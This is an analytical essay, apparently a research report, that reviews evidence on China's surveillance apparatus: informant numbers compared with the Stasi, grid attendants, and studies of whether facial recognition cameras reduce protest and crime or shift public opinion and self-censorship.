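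Pei relies on yearbooks that most of China's nearly 3,000 county-level governments publish. He found many of them in a Hong Kong library, along with local police histories from the 1990s and early 2000s, when officials released more sensitive material. He estimated national totals from the counties that disclosed figures.

| | East Germany, late 1980s | China, Pei's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 16 million | 1.4 billion |
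| Secret police | 91,015 | 60,000 to 100,000, not counting the Ministry of State Security |
| Informers on paper | 109,000 to 189,000 | 9.8 to 15.4 million |
| Informers as a share of the population | 0.7 to 1.2% | 0.7 to 1.1% |

The shares are almost identical, but the informants do different work. China's total counts only the most ordinary kind of informant and leaves out those the police recruit. Pei told Cheung that only about 3 percent of what ordinary informants report concerns dissidents, banned religious groups and other supposed enemies. The rest is about local problems and what people are saying.

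Pei told Behuniak (2024), in the interview *Professor Minxin Pei on his book “The Sentinel State”*, that about 60 percent of China's informants were inactive, judging by some local reports. If that holds nationally, China has 4 to 6 million active informants. Pei thinks the inactive ones are still useful, because people who know that informants are everywhere don't trust their colleagues enough to organise. This is hard to reconcile with his view that most Chinese citizens are unaware of much of the surveillance around them.

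The people under watch appear on two lists. The police keep the Key Population list, which is mostly former prisoners and drug users. Only about 3 percent of them count as political threats. Local authorities choose the people on the second list, the Key Individuals, who include many more political targets. Pei puts the total for both lists at 7.3 to 12.7 million people, according to China Leadership Monitor.

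That range is uncertain. Pei told Behuniak that the police list has about 5 million names and that the other list is 15 to 50 percent longer, which would put the total between about 10.7 and 12.5 million. A Hoover Institution account of his research puts the number of people under surveillance at only 3 million. The estimate evidently depends heavily on which records and definitions he used.

Mao's government watched more people than this without computers. According to Pei, it kept roughly 20 million people under surveillance, mostly former landlords, rich peasants and capitalists, and controlled them by forbidding them to move. The system was crude and often broke down. After the Great Leap Forward wrecked the economy, the government dismissed many police and could not keep its files up to date.

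Reviewers have mostly accepted Pei's account. The Harvard political scientist Elizabeth Perry, in *China's Governance in the "New Era" of Xi Jinping*, finds it more credible because Martin Dimitrov reached similar conclusions in a separate study of China and communist Bulgaria. But both men relied partly on the same kinds of local records, so they could share errors. Perry also notes that the views of ordinary citizens are largely missing. Alrawi (2024), in *Pei's Sentinel State*, wanted more theory, including work on chilling effects, and concrete solutions.

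Neither reviewer tested the numbers. The weakest step is probably extrapolating from the counties that published figures to the whole country, since counties with more informants may have been more likely to publish. Even less is known about the professionals. Pei (2024) acknowledges in *Piercing the Veil of Secrecy* that there is little information on the size and methods of China's two domestic security services.

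### A warden for every thousand people

China also pays people to watch neighbourhoods openly. In the early 2000s Beijing began dividing residential areas into small units called grids, and the central government extended the scheme nationwide about ten years later. A typical grid has about 300 households, or 1,000 people. An attendant patrols it and uses a phone app to report problems with safety, traffic, rubbish or "social stability". Officials at the next level deal with the report or pass it up. At one attendant per grid, covering the whole country would take about 1.4 million people.

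Perry writes that grids have surveillance cameras and are monitored by employees of the neighbourhood or village committee. During the Covid-19 pandemic, local authorities used the grids to check health codes and enforce quarantines, including a 76-day lockdown of more than 10 million people in Wuhan.

Wuhan also exposed a weakness of the system. Attendants could enforce orders from above very effectively, but bad news had to travel up through officials who wanted a promotion. Just before the pandemic, the party's security officials had chosen the city to showcase its methods of gathering information. Yet local officials silenced doctors who tried to raise the alarm, and the head of China's disease control agency learned of the outbreak from social media, according to a study by Dali Yang that Perry reviews.

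### How many people it would take to watch the cameras

If China has 700 million cameras, the highest figure in common use, they film for 16.8 billion hours a day (700 million × 24). Someone who watches ten screens for eight hours covers 80 of those hours, so watching everything live would take 210 million people a day (16.8 billion ÷ 80). That many people would be about 15 percent of the population and more than 100 times China's 2 million uniformed police.

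The camera count is an estimate, and 350 million cameras would need half as many watchers. But even the 20 million cameras once attributed to Skynet would need 6 million watchers, three times the size of the police force.

The sum still overstates what software saves, because no government would pay people to watch most of the footage, which shows empty stairwells and people going to work. Police gain more from searching last week's footage for one face, which even 210 million people watching live could not have done.

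Following people in person takes no less labor. Local governments sometimes assign five people to watch one target. Doing this for everyone on Pei's two lists would take 37 to 64 million watchers, which is presumably why they do it only for a few targets and for a few days.

### Whether people mind machines less

A government may also lose less goodwill through digital surveillance. Xu's *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences* describes an experiment with 539 students at two Chinese universities in March 2019. The students imagined that their university was moving them to a shabby old dormitory without lowering the rent, and that residents were considering an online complaint to the Ministry of Education.

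Some students then read that the university had promised benefits to a few residents, who would secretly report anyone who took part. Others read that it could identify participants through its internet servers. A control group read that the university didn't know who was involved. The main results come from 353 students who answered the same questions before and after reading this, and show the change relative to the control group:

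| | Informers | Internet monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in other residents (0–10, average 6.1) | down 1.4 | down 0.6 |
| Approval of the university (0–10, average 5.2) | down 1.4 | no significant change |
| Share of residents expected to join (average 43.7%) | down 17.9 points | down 15.8 points |
| Own willingness to complain (1–4, average 2.3) | no significant change | down 0.28 |

Both kinds of surveillance made students expect far fewer others to join. Xu's further analysis suggests that this expectation, rather than the loss of trust, put students off complaining. Xu concludes that digital surveillance deters people about as well as informers do and provokes less resentment, which would help explain why it has spread so fast.

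The experiment is only indirect evidence about cameras, because the digital version described internet monitoring. The complaint was also made online, where students would expect a server to record it but a room-mate might never see it. The informer version included bribery and betrayal, so students may have objected to those more than to being watched by a person. People can also resent being watched by machines, as the attacks on Hong Kong's smart lampposts showed.

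### Replacing informants or directing them

Informers learn what people intend because people tell them. "Paule" could report that activists were about to found a movement, while a camera outside the house would have shown only guests arriving. An informer can also ask questions or steer a group from inside, which the Stasi occasionally had its informers do.

Cameras record people whom nobody suspected at the time, while an informer knows only a limited circle and is unlikely to remember which strangers were on a station platform three weeks ago. Software can confuse two faces by mistake, but some informers, as Xu notes, denounce innocent people to settle private quarrels.

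A police history from Shaanxi province gives some idea of which informants cameras could replace. About 40 percent of the informants police recruited watched particular places, such as railway stations, shopping malls and libraries. Cameras can do much of that work. Another 10 percent infiltrated gangs, dissident groups and underground churches, which cameras can't do. The other half told their handlers what they heard, and software that reads messages could probably supply some of that information.

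Facial recognition seems to be replacing some police staff, since agencies that bought more of it later hired fewer people. There is no comparable evidence that China has cut its number of informants.

More often, police use software to decide where to send officers. Pei told Behuniak that every Key Individual's details go into a national database, and that the system alerts the local police when one of them arrives in another city. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that facial recognition lets the authorities reach organisers before a protest grows. In either case, an officer still has to find the person. The alert gives the officer a name and a place, but a neighbour or colleague may be able to explain why the person travelled.

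## Whether it reduces protest

Facial recognition probably does reduce protest in Chinese cities, though nobody knows by how much. Cameras without it seem mostly to move protests a few streets away. The evidence comes from studies comparing Chinese cities and counties that bought a lot of surveillance equipment with those that bought little. Police buy more where they expect trouble, which makes the comparison difficult. Researchers can also count only the protests that reach the news or social media, so they can't distinguish a protest that censors hid from one that never happened.

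### Police buy more after unrest

Beraja and colleagues ran the best-known test, using records from 344 prefectures, the level of government between a province and a county. They took 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database of events that software extracts from news reports around the world. In an average prefecture, only about a quarter of the unrest was protests, such as demonstrations and hunger strikes. The rest was demands, for example for aid or a change of leader, and threats, for example of a boycott. The economists then searched nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for those that police and other security bodies had awarded to facial recognition companies.

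They found that unrest leads security agencies to buy more facial recognition. When a prefecture had 18 more events of unrest in one quarter (one standard deviation, a measure of how far numbers typically lie from their average), its agencies signed about 0.7 more contracts in the next (about 0.2 standard deviations). Purchases rose only slightly before unrest, jumped in the quarter after it and then fell back, so police seem to have been reacting to trouble rather than preparing for it. The agencies also bought more high-resolution cameras at the same time.

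Officials seem to care more about disorder than about what the protesters want. Local governments spend more on digital surveillance after many protests, and much more after violent ones, but what the protests are about makes no significant difference.

Given these buying habits, comparing prefectures with each other could make facial recognition look like a cause of unrest, because the places with the most unrest buy the most of it. Comparing one prefecture before and after a purchase could instead make it look more effective than it is, because a calmer quarter usually follows an exceptionally bad one, whatever the police buy.

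### Using the weather as a test

Beraja and colleagues tried to get round this problem by using the weather, which affects how likely people are to gather but which the police can't control. They used an algorithm to find which combinations of 18 daily weather measurements, including rainfall, wind speed and visibility, best predicted unrest. They then checked whether the same protest-friendly weather led to less unrest where the police had already bought more facial recognition.

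Police AI reduced protest. In a prefecture with an average stock of police AI (everything bought up to the previous quarter), a one standard deviation increase in protest-friendly weather raised unrest by 0.918 standard deviations. Where the stock was one standard deviation larger, the effect was 0.227 smaller, a reduction of about a quarter. Weather that would bring four extra events at the average stock would bring about three.

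Buying cameras alone had no such effect. Buying cameras and facial recognition together had a larger effect. A one standard deviation increase in the combined stock cut the effect of the weather on protest by about 60 percent.

Beraja and colleagues found that AI purchases by schools, hospitals and public banks had no significant effect on unrest. If places that buy AI simply had more competent governments, those purchases should also go with less unrest. Neither past unrest nor local leaders' prospects of promotion changed how strongly a prefecture reacted to the weather.

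Police hiring had already fallen a year after these purchases, which suggests that the police were not buying the software for show. Accounting for hiring barely changed the estimated effect on unrest, so a change in the number of officers doesn't seem to explain the result.

### How much weight the result can bear

The estimated cut of a quarter is imprecise. The baseline version, which controls for local income, is compatible with anything from almost no effect to a cut of about half. Its result is statistically significant at the 10 percent level but narrowly misses the usual 5 percent standard. It meets that standard when the model also accounts for population.

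This imprecision also weakens the comparison with schools and hospitals. Their purchases had a small negative effect too, and the difference between that effect and the effect of police purchases could be due to chance.

Weather alone predicted local unrest poorly. The algorithm did better when it combined the weather with unrest elsewhere in China on the same day, and its strongest predictor was thunder on a day with unrest elsewhere. Part of the supposedly random variation therefore comes from nationwide discontent. Prefectures with a lot of police AI might react differently to that discontent for reasons other than the AI, such as being richer. The controls for income, population and government revenue account for some of these reasons, but not for any that the economists couldn't measure.

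AI stock is not randomly distributed across prefectures either. In average weather, prefectures with one standard deviation more of the combined camera and AI stock had about 0.25 standard deviations more unrest. In the model, a larger combined stock is associated with less unrest only when protest weather is more than about 0.4 standard deviations above average. The obvious explanation is that places with more unrest buy more equipment. But if big buyers differ from small ones in ways that the controls miss, those differences might also explain why unrest there responded less to the weather.

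The reduction of a quarter also applies only to the extra unrest that favourable weather brings. In average weather, one standard deviation more facial recognition went with only 0.008 standard deviations less unrest, or about one event fewer every seven quarters. This difference is no longer statistically significant once the model accounts for population. This result doesn't support the idea that the software had transformed public order by 2020, but it doesn't refute the study either, because police buying in troubled places could be hiding a larger reduction.

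It is also uncertain what the police bought. Beraja and colleagues counted a contract as a facial recognition purchase based on which company won it. Their list of companies includes Hikvision, which also sells many ordinary cameras. And a signed contract doesn't show that anyone got the system working.

MIT News' *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges* quotes Beraja as saying the results suggest the technology is "effective in chilling unrest", but it also reports that the economists admit in their paper that they could not estimate this effect directly. They add that China does not owe its stability mainly to AI, at least not yet. The contracts they studied end in 2019, well before police began adding the current generation of models to their cameras, so the effect could be larger today.

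### When censors remove the evidence

Beraja and colleagues give three reasons for trusting news reports from a country that censors them. Censors have generally not targeted local unrest of this kind. The counts are close to those from other sources, such as Radio Free Asia. The results are also similar for protests, demands and threats, even though censors probably treat these differently. The third reason is the strongest, but it does not rule out the possibility that a local government buys facial recognition and also gets better at keeping unrest out of the news. If it tried hardest when unrest was at its worst, the data would show the same pattern the economists found.

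Censorship can lower the number of protests that researchers count. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor 2026* (2026) recorded 846 protests and other acts of dissent from April to June, 45 percent fewer than in the same months of 2025. Freedom House thinks censorship probably explains much of the drop in its count. In February, China's internet regulator had told social media platforms to remove or hide content that "incites negative feelings". Freedom House estimates that protest posts on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, fell by half from March to June compared with the year before the campaign.

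Chinese police were also adding AI to their cameras in 2026. A researcher who compared those purchases with the number of recorded protests, without knowing about the order to the platforms, could easily credit the software with a drop that the censors had caused. Even before that order, two-thirds of the 2,970 Douyin posts about protest from June to December 2025 that Freedom House examined had disappeared.

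### Cameras move protests round the corner

*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a newer study presented to the American Sociological Association in August 2026, located surveillance cameras using street-view photographs instead of purchasing records. It used software to search 8.2 million photographs from 577,637 locations in China, then compared the cameras' positions with those of 136,330 protests, almost 15 times as many events as Beraja and colleagues had.

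Protests were less common in the most heavily monitored places, but the effect reached only about 200 metres. There was weaker evidence of extra protests between 200 and 400 metres away, and no effect beyond 400 metres. Villagers who planned to protest outside a county government building might see cameras at the gate and gather at the next junction instead, so the county would still have a protest. This would explain why camera density had no reliable effect on the number of protests in a whole city.

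Facial recognition, by contrast, was associated with substantially fewer protests across the city, especially where there were many cameras. The paper's explanation is that cameras only make the people in front of them cautious, while facial recognition helps the police reach organisers early. The software needs pictures, so it works better where there are more cameras.

Two studies using different records of unrest found much the same pattern, which makes the result considerably more believable than either study alone. But both measured facial recognition by what governments had bought. Police buy more of it in places with more unrest, which should make cities with facial recognition appear to have more protests, yet the newer study found fewer. Other biases would make facial recognition appear to reduce protest, for example if the same cities were richer or better at censorship.

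Cities that buy facial recognition may also monitor their own staff more closely. The Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026), a summary from Brown University, describes research by the sociologist Han Zhang on 51,611 purchasing contracts. Many Chinese cities now track their grid attendants, who must carry phones that report their location and must upload live photographs to prove they are on patrol. Protests fell by a statistically significant amount in cities that introduced this monitoring.

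Han Zhang argues that watching citizens and watching attendants can each reduce protest on its own. But a city that buys one system may well buy the other, so it is hard to tell which one worked. Beraja and colleagues counted contracts with smart-city and urban management offices as security purchases, so some of their police AI may have been used to manage staff. If so, part of the reduction came from attendants who knocked on more doors because their supervisors could see when they skipped visits. That would probably fit Pei's view that organisation matters more than devices in China.

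### More arrests and slower growth in welfare

Protest counts don't show what happens to the people who might have organised protests. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2020) looks at arrests and local budgets instead. Xu starts from the idea that dictators usually can't tell determined opponents from people who are merely discontented, so they have to keep everyone reasonably satisfied, for example by spending more on welfare. If surveillance reveals who the determined opponents are, the government can arrest them and has less reason to spend money on everyone else.

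Xu tested this on the Golden Shield, the national police programme, which reached different counties at different times. Xu used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in counties that already had the system with the change over the same years in counties that did not. The method assumes that both groups would otherwise have developed in parallel. Their earlier trends were similar, which supports this assumption.

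The programme's first phase, which the early counties completed in 2005, combined databases of residents with internet monitoring and identity card readers in places such as hotels, stations and ticket offices. It did not depend on street cameras. A local official in Sichuan told Xu that when a blacklisted petitioner booked a ticket to Beijing or the provincial capital, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey. Counties with the completed system later spent between 3.6 and 11.6 percent more on public security than the others, depending on the statistical method.

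The second phase brought street cameras to about 660 pilot counties and districts between 2008 and 2012. Using lists compiled by human rights groups, Xu found that each pilot county detained about 0.1 more political prisoners a year, compared with an average of 0.13 for all counties. The increase is proportionally large but amounts to only about 60 more people a year across all the pilot counties. The result held when Xu left out Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, where political arrests are most common.

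Welfare spending grew by about 31 million yuan less per county in the counties that completed the first phase early than in other counties, while security spending grew by about 29 million yuan more. The number of hospital beds also grew more slowly in the camera pilot counties, though education showed no significant change. Xu also treats lower farm output as a sign of weaker public investment, but this is less convincing because a county that was turning into a city might install cameras and lose farmland at the same time.

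None of this measures protest directly. Extra arrests could mean that the police stopped protests while people were still planning them, or that there was more dissent to punish. Most of the cameras were also installed before facial recognition improved in the mid-2010s, so the study is better evidence about digital surveillance in general than about AI.

By 2017 the pilot counties no longer detained more political prisoners than other counties. Xu suggests that the police may already have arrested most dissidents, or that dissidents had learned to hide. A simpler possibility is that few counties without cameras were left for comparison. The pilots were supposed to demonstrate the cameras to other counties, and many of those had probably installed their own by then.

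Surveillance may also discourage people whom the police never arrest from protesting. In 2015, explosions at the port of Tianjin killed 173 people, and the authorities immediately stepped up online monitoring and censorship. Xu found that, in a national survey of nearly 11,000 people, those interviewed just after the explosions had less confidence in their ability to speak freely and petition the government than those interviewed just before. This could be a response to the surveillance, but the disaster might also have made people doubt that it was worthwhile to petition officials who had failed to prevent it.

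### The protests of 2022

Both sides of the argument can cite the protests against China's Covid-19 controls in November 2022. They began after a fire in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, killed at least ten people in an apartment building under lockdown. *The A4 Movement* (Thornton, 2023) counts protests and vigils in at least 39 cities and at more than 200 colleges and universities. Many participants held up blank sheets of A4 paper to represent what they could not say. According to Human Rights Watch (2023), thousands of people took part, and some chanted "Down with the Communist Party!"

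By then China had spent years building its surveillance system. *After a Wave of Protests, China's Silent Crackdown*, an essay in the Journal of Democracy, describes the system as unprecedented in scope and intensity. Yet the system did not prevent people from gathering across the country.

The China Project offers a good explanation, which is that officials had to know whom to stop. They had previously used the health codes on people's phones, which were meant to control infection, to keep known protesters away from demonstrations in big cities. Turning a person's code red barred them from trains and public places. Such measures were much less useful against people who had never attracted suspicion and who met in open streets, where nobody had to scan a code to enter. Facial recognition has the same limit if it works mainly by finding organisers, because a vigil that students start within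 hours of a fire may have no organisers.

The police were much more effective afterwards. According to an account in the Deccan Herald, a Beijing protester named Zhang wore a balaclava and goggles, and changed his jacket when he thought plainclothes officers were following him. Police called him the next day and said his phone had been in the area. Three officers were at his door 20 minutes later, although he had not given them his address. Another protester, Wang, had taken off his mask for a time. An officer told him that facial recognition had identified him and there would be no second chance.

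Zhang was terrified, and thought it would be very hard to get people onto the streets again. Most of the people the police traced seem to have received only a warning and promised not to protest again, but by January NPR (2023) had confirmed eight arrests. Police detained one of the eight, an editor, at her family's home in Changsha on Christmas Eve and took her to Beijing.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to cameras. Wang Shengsheng, a lawyer who advised protesters, told AFP (2022) that police in Beijing may have used phone location data, while those in some other cities seemed to have relied on surveillance footage and facial recognition. Yang (2022) reported in *China fights lockdown protests by targeting smartphones* that police in large cities were also checking people's phones at random. Thornton adds that police used informants and the contacts of people already under arrest.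 The officer's statement to Wang is not conclusive either, because the police benefit if protesters believe that the cameras recognise everyone.

The protests soon faded, but this is not good evidence that surveillance works, because the government also abandoned most of the restrictions on 7 December. Thornton doubts that the protests were the main reason for this but thinks they affected the timing. People may have stayed at home because they were frightened or because they were satisfied, and we can't tell which mattered more from the fact that the protests ended. Thornton also describes an activist's argument that there was no organisation uniting workers, students and supporters abroad. If so, the movement might have faded anyway.

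*The CCP After the Zero-Covid Fail*, another Journal of Democracy essay, suggested that the protests might begin a more contentious era. Protest has remained common. Freedom House recorded 15,820 acts of dissent between June 2022 and the end of June 2026, though most were unlike the 2022 marches. Homeowners led 36 percent of the acts recorded in the latest quarter, workers 24 percent and rural residents 18 percent.

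Facial recognition probably adds little in many of these cases. Homeowners complaining about fees usually want officials to know who they are, and the property company already has their names and addresses. Surveillance could therefore discourage people from calling for the party to step down while having almost no effect on disputes about wages or housing. A study that counts each as one protest would not show this difference, and would give a dozen homeowners the same weight as a march of several thousand people.

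### Evidence that would settle it

The best test would be a software fault that disabled facial recognition in several cities for months. If protests increased there but not in similar cities, it would be hard to attribute the difference to wealth or local politics. Introducing the systems in random order would work equally well, but police ministries seem unlikely to do that for research. Even knowing when existing systems began working would be better than relying on contract dates.

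Researchers also need a count of protests that does not depend on what censors leave online. Local Chinese police presumably keep records of the incidents they attend. Historians can study the Stasi's files because the East German government collapsed, but the Chinese records may stay closed as long as the party is in power. Leaked records from even a few cities would show how many protests are missing from public counts, and whether more are missing after a city buys facial recognition.

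There appears to be no comparable statistical study of Russia or Iran. The preventive arrests in the Moscow metro show that police can use cameras to keep known activists off the streets, but not how many protests this prevented.

Researchers could make some progress with existing data. Freedom House has identified at least 28 cases since 2024 in which hundreds of people gathered, often quickly, after a death or other personal tragedy. If facial recognition reduces protest by exposing organisers, planned protests should become rarer after a city buys it, while sudden ones like these should continue much as before. If it works mainly through fear, both kinds should decline. If protests declined on Douyin but not in records from outside social media, censorship would be the likely explanation.

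## What it does to crime, obedience and public opinion

Street cameras probably reduce crime in Chinese cities, and many residents feel slightly safer because of them. The cameras seem to make people more obedient, but only for a while. Most Chinese survey respondents approve of street cameras, but far fewer approve of the government monitoring their phones. Fear of the state distorts these answers, though it probably doesn't explain why phone monitoring gets less approval than cameras.

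### Crime falls faster where there are more cameras

Cities with more crime may buy more cameras, just as cities with more unrest do. To isolate the cameras' effect on crime, *Keeping an eye on the villain* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used data on where camera manufacturers were already based. Cities with local manufacturers installed more cameras, and a factory's location presumably has little to do with a city's crime rate. From 2014 to 2019, crime fell significantly faster in cities with denser camera networks.

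The fall was larger for crimes that happen in public view, as one would expect if cameras were responsible, since a camera may deter bag-snatching but not phone fraud. The main doubt is that the factories may tend to be in cities with growing industries, where crime may have fallen because more people had jobs. That could also reduce street theft more than fraud.

ChinaFile's *The Police’s Strength Is Limited, but the People’s Strength Is Boundless* reports that crime in China is much higher than official statistics suggest, and that volunteers handle many minor incidents instead of the police. These missing cases would mislead a study of cameras' effect on crime only if the cameras changed how many cases went unrecorded. A police chief who had just spent heavily on cameras would have a reason to record fewer crimes, but the cameras might also reveal crimes that nobody had reported.

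Evidence from Colombia makes the Chinese result more believable. Gómez, Mejía and Tobón studied a programme in Medellín that allocated cameras almost at random, and reported in *The Deterrent Effect of Surveillance Cameras on Crime* (2020) that crimes and arrests fell. The police had no extra capacity to monitor the cameras and could not use the footage in prosecutions, so the cameras must have worked by deterring offenders. The economists found no sign that crime moved to nearby streets, whereas protests in China apparently do move when cameras go up.

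The Medellín cameras reduced crime without facial recognition or linked police files. Most of the cameras that Chinese cities were installing in the 2010s also lacked facial recognition. So the public-safety case is much stronger for ordinary cameras than for the AI governments are now adding to them. AI may help the police solve more crimes, but neither study shows how much it helps.

Ma and colleagues roughly estimate that preventing one crime costs about $6,373, which they consider highly cost-effective. That would be a low price for preventing a violent robbery but a high one for preventing a bicycle theft. Hong Kong's US$730 million expansion would have to prevent about 115,000 crimes by 2036–37 to match that cost per crime.

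### Who feels safer

People can feel safer without being safer, so researchers have to measure the two separately. *The heterogeneous impact of public security cameras on safety perceptions in cities* (2025), by Liang, Liu and colleagues, compares how much Chinese cities spent per person on surveillance equipment with how safe their residents felt. The spending figures come from 22,572 contracts that police signed between 2013 and 2017. The data on feelings of safety come from a national household survey in 2016 and 2018, which asked 11,411 urban residents whether they felt their community was safe.

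Residents of cities that had spent more on surveillance felt safer and were less afraid of walking alone at night, of burglary, and of becoming a target by displaying wealth. But the effect on general feelings of safety was tiny. By the study's main estimate, doubling a city's spending was associated with a rise of about 0.014 points on a four-point scale. The paper's summary gives a rise of 0.2 points for 10 percent more spending, about 100 times what its regression table implies.

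China may not have had much room to reduce crime. Liang and colleagues cite a homicide rate of 0.46 per 100,000 people, compared with a world average of 5.6.

Migrants, people who had moved from elsewhere, felt no safer on average, except for those with close local friends or neighbours they trusted. Liang and colleagues suggest that migrants know less about the local cameras and feel less protected by local institutions. The evidence that migrants differ from locals is fairly weak, though, because the sample had far fewer migrants, which makes an effect harder to detect, and a direct test of the difference between the groups was significant only at the 10 percent level.

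Cameras also made no noticeable difference in cities where people had little trust in the local authorities. This makes sense, since a camera reassures only people who expect those watching the footage to help.

The researchers tried to rule out the possibility that safer cities buy more cameras. They used earlier protests to predict camera purchases, because police buy equipment after unrest. This method assumes that protests affect residents' sense of safety only through these purchases, which is doubtful because a violent protest could leave people nervous for years.

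### Obedience that wears off

If cameras make people police themselves, a government could secure obedience without punishing many people. Chen and Zhan (2025) tested this in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, using two pilot surveillance projects in China that happened to coincide with two national social surveys. Compliance rose significantly when the surveillance was new. Chen and Zhan argue that people controlled their own behaviour and watched one another, without direct coercion.

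The effect then faded, and reinforcing the surveillance did not restore it. Chen and Zhan think people got used to being watched and decided that disobeying was less risky than they had thought. Someone might reach that conclusion after breaking a minor rule in front of a new camera and hearing nothing about it. Iranian women may have concluded something similar when most of the warnings about headscarves led to no further punishment.

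Both the rise and the fall have other possible explanations. People who have just learned they are being watched may be more careful about what they tell an interviewer, so part of the initial rise could reflect a change in their answers rather than their behaviour. The later decline could have occurred because other places installed similar systems, as probably happened with the pilot counties in Xu's study of political arrests.

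Even so, the result counts against Schneier and Penney's prediction that AI surveillance will produce lasting conformity. They could reply that they mean a different system, one that catches and fines almost every offender. People would have less reason to relax if the fines kept coming. No government seems to have run such a system long enough to test this.

Self-censorship is a form of obedience that is easier to measure. *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (Karpa, 2026) reports an online experiment with 5,025 people in Kazakhstan in November 2023. One group read a reminder that the government might be able to access information about their online activity. A second read that encryption protected their answers, and a third read neither message. All three groups then answered questions on both politically sensitive and harmless subjects.

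The reminder increased self-censorship on the sensitive questions by 3.3 percentage points. Nearly all of the effect came from people who follow foreign media, whose self-censorship rose by 6.1 points, compared with 0.9 for everyone else. Karpa attributes this to better-informed people knowing which subjects are dangerous. If they also censor themselves in ordinary conversation, the people who stay quiet are those most likely to know something their neighbours have not heard.

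The promise of encryption made no detectable difference. Many participants may not have believed it, because in 2019 Kazakhstan's government briefly made internet users install a certificate that could decrypt their traffic. The group that read neither message probably also included people who were already censoring themselves. The 3.3 points therefore measure the effect of one more reminder, not the total effect of living under surveillance.

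### Cameras are popular, phone monitoring is not

In *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?* (2025), the same two political scientists, Chen and Zhan, studied how far public approval extends. In the spring of 2023 they surveyed 2,133 Chinese internet users, most of them under 40. Everyone read that digital surveillance helps to catch criminals and control epidemics. One group read only this. A second also read that the state was using surveillance to collect and analyse data on citizens' daily activities. A third read instead that officials had used it to suppress dissent, for example by monitoring homeowners on camera as they defended their rights together. A fourth read both additions.

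Chen and Zhan took their examples from Chinese state media, so none of this was secret. Respondents then rated four kinds of surveillance from 1 (strongly oppose) to 4 (strongly support):

| Measure | Average support | Fall among those who read about both monitoring and repression |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras in public places | about 3.35 | 0.12 |
| Cameras in housing compounds | about 3.30 | 0.14 |
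| Tracking phone locations | about 2.7 | 0.27 |
| Analysing phone use, such as chats and searches | about 2.2 | 0.22 |

Support for street cameras remained well above 3 ("support") even among people who had just read about officials using them against homeowners. Reading this reduced support for phone location tracking by more than twice as much. Chen and Zhan suspect that people were reminded of the travel controls during the pandemic.

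Phone location may also be the tool police use most. Chen and Zhan interviewed officers in a southern Chinese city in 2022 and found that the officers preferred it because it was convenient and accurate. They needed only city-level permission to get the data, while WeChat data required provincial approval. The public objects least to the form of surveillance that these officers relied on less than phone location.

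Guo and Kostka surveyed 4,507 people in mainland China for *Knowing Is Disturbing* (2025), using different versions of a story about a fictional character called Xiao Zhang. In one version, Xiao Zhang learns from a friend that cameras at stations and on roads record everyone's face and movements. In another, Xiao Zhang discovers that the authorities are recording Xiao Zhang's own payments, journeys and chats. Other versions dealt with censorship, either alone or combined with surveillance.

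Every version with surveillance or censorship made people feel less positive than a version with neither. Anger, fear and other negative feelings rose significantly in only three of the eight versions, and in all three the authorities were monitoring Xiao Zhang personally. Personal surveillance also reduced support about twice as much as cameras in public places did.

But support changed mainly when people imagined themselves as Xiao Zhang. When Guo and Kostka asked about the government's real digital policies, most versions of the story made no significant difference. The clearest exception was personal surveillance, which reduced support for real policies by about half as much as in the story. The experiment shows that people dislike the idea of the state watching them personally, but it is much weaker evidence that learning about surveillance turns them against their government.

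The researchers' 50 interviews help to explain why. Many people said they barely noticed street cameras or didn't mind them. One said ordinary people had nothing to worry about and "only criminals will mind", but objected to cameras in the place where they slept. This person also liked being able to replay the footage after a theft. People were much angrier about the monitoring of private WeChat conversations, which one interviewee found disgusting.

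Karpa and Rochlitz (2024), in *Authoritarian Surveillance and Public Support for Digital Governance Solutions*, found that awareness of possible government misuse also lowered support for digital government tools in Russia, Turkey, Germany, the United States and Estonia. In Russia and China, though, people are less likely to hear about the misuse. Chinese officials also promote the cameras. *Reassurance and pride* (2026) examined 8,096 posts about Skynet and Sharp Eyes from verified government and state-media accounts on the social network Weibo.

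### What people say when the state may be listening

Chinese citizens may be afraid to answer questions about surveillance. In *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024), Carter, Carter and Schick measured how much fear might affect people's answers. They ran two online surveys in 2020, each of about 2,000 people, and first asked directly about the government. In the first survey, about 94 percent said they supported Xi Jinping.

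The researchers then used a list experiment. Half of the respondents see three harmless statements and say only how many they agree with. The other half see the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I support Comrade Xi Jinping's leadership". If the first group agrees with 1.5 statements on average and the second with 2.2, about 70 percent must agree with the extra statement, but no individual has revealed a view on it.

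Support for Xi fell to between 65 and 70 percent with this method. Just over half agreed that China's system of government was the best they could think of, down from at least 85 percent. Nearly 40 percent indicated that they would not join a protest because they feared the consequences. When asked directly, only about 5 percent of all respondents, or 8 percent of those unwilling to protest, had given fear as the reason.

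Carter and colleagues think even the lower figures may overstate support, because people may worry that someone can monitor an online survey. They estimated that direct questions inflate support by 28.5 percentage points on average. Other researchers have found much less concealment. Nicholson and Huang, who asked about trust in government in *Making the List*, found a gap of between 5 and 14 points. *In Search of Self-Censorship* (2020) cites experiments in which Chinese respondents' answers were no more politically correct when they believed the survey had links to the Communist Party. This could mean that they weren't afraid, or that they assumed the party could see their answers anyway.

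Neither of the surveys on attitudes to surveillance used a list experiment, but both tried to limit self-censorship. Guo and Kostka used the story of Xiao Zhang partly so that people could criticise surveillance without criticising their own government. Answers about real life were 4.9 percent more positive than answers about the story, which they interpret as moderate self-censorship. They also suggest that people may play down the surveillance in their own lives to cope with it. Another possibility is that people sincerely consider their own situation better than Xiao Zhang's, which was rather bleak in most versions of the story.

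Chen and Zhan left out a neutral option so that nobody could use it to hide their opinion, though a frightened person might then have chosen "support". They also compared how often each person avoided sensitive questions with how often they avoided harmless ones, and their results held when they took this into account. The check can't detect someone who answers every question but lies.

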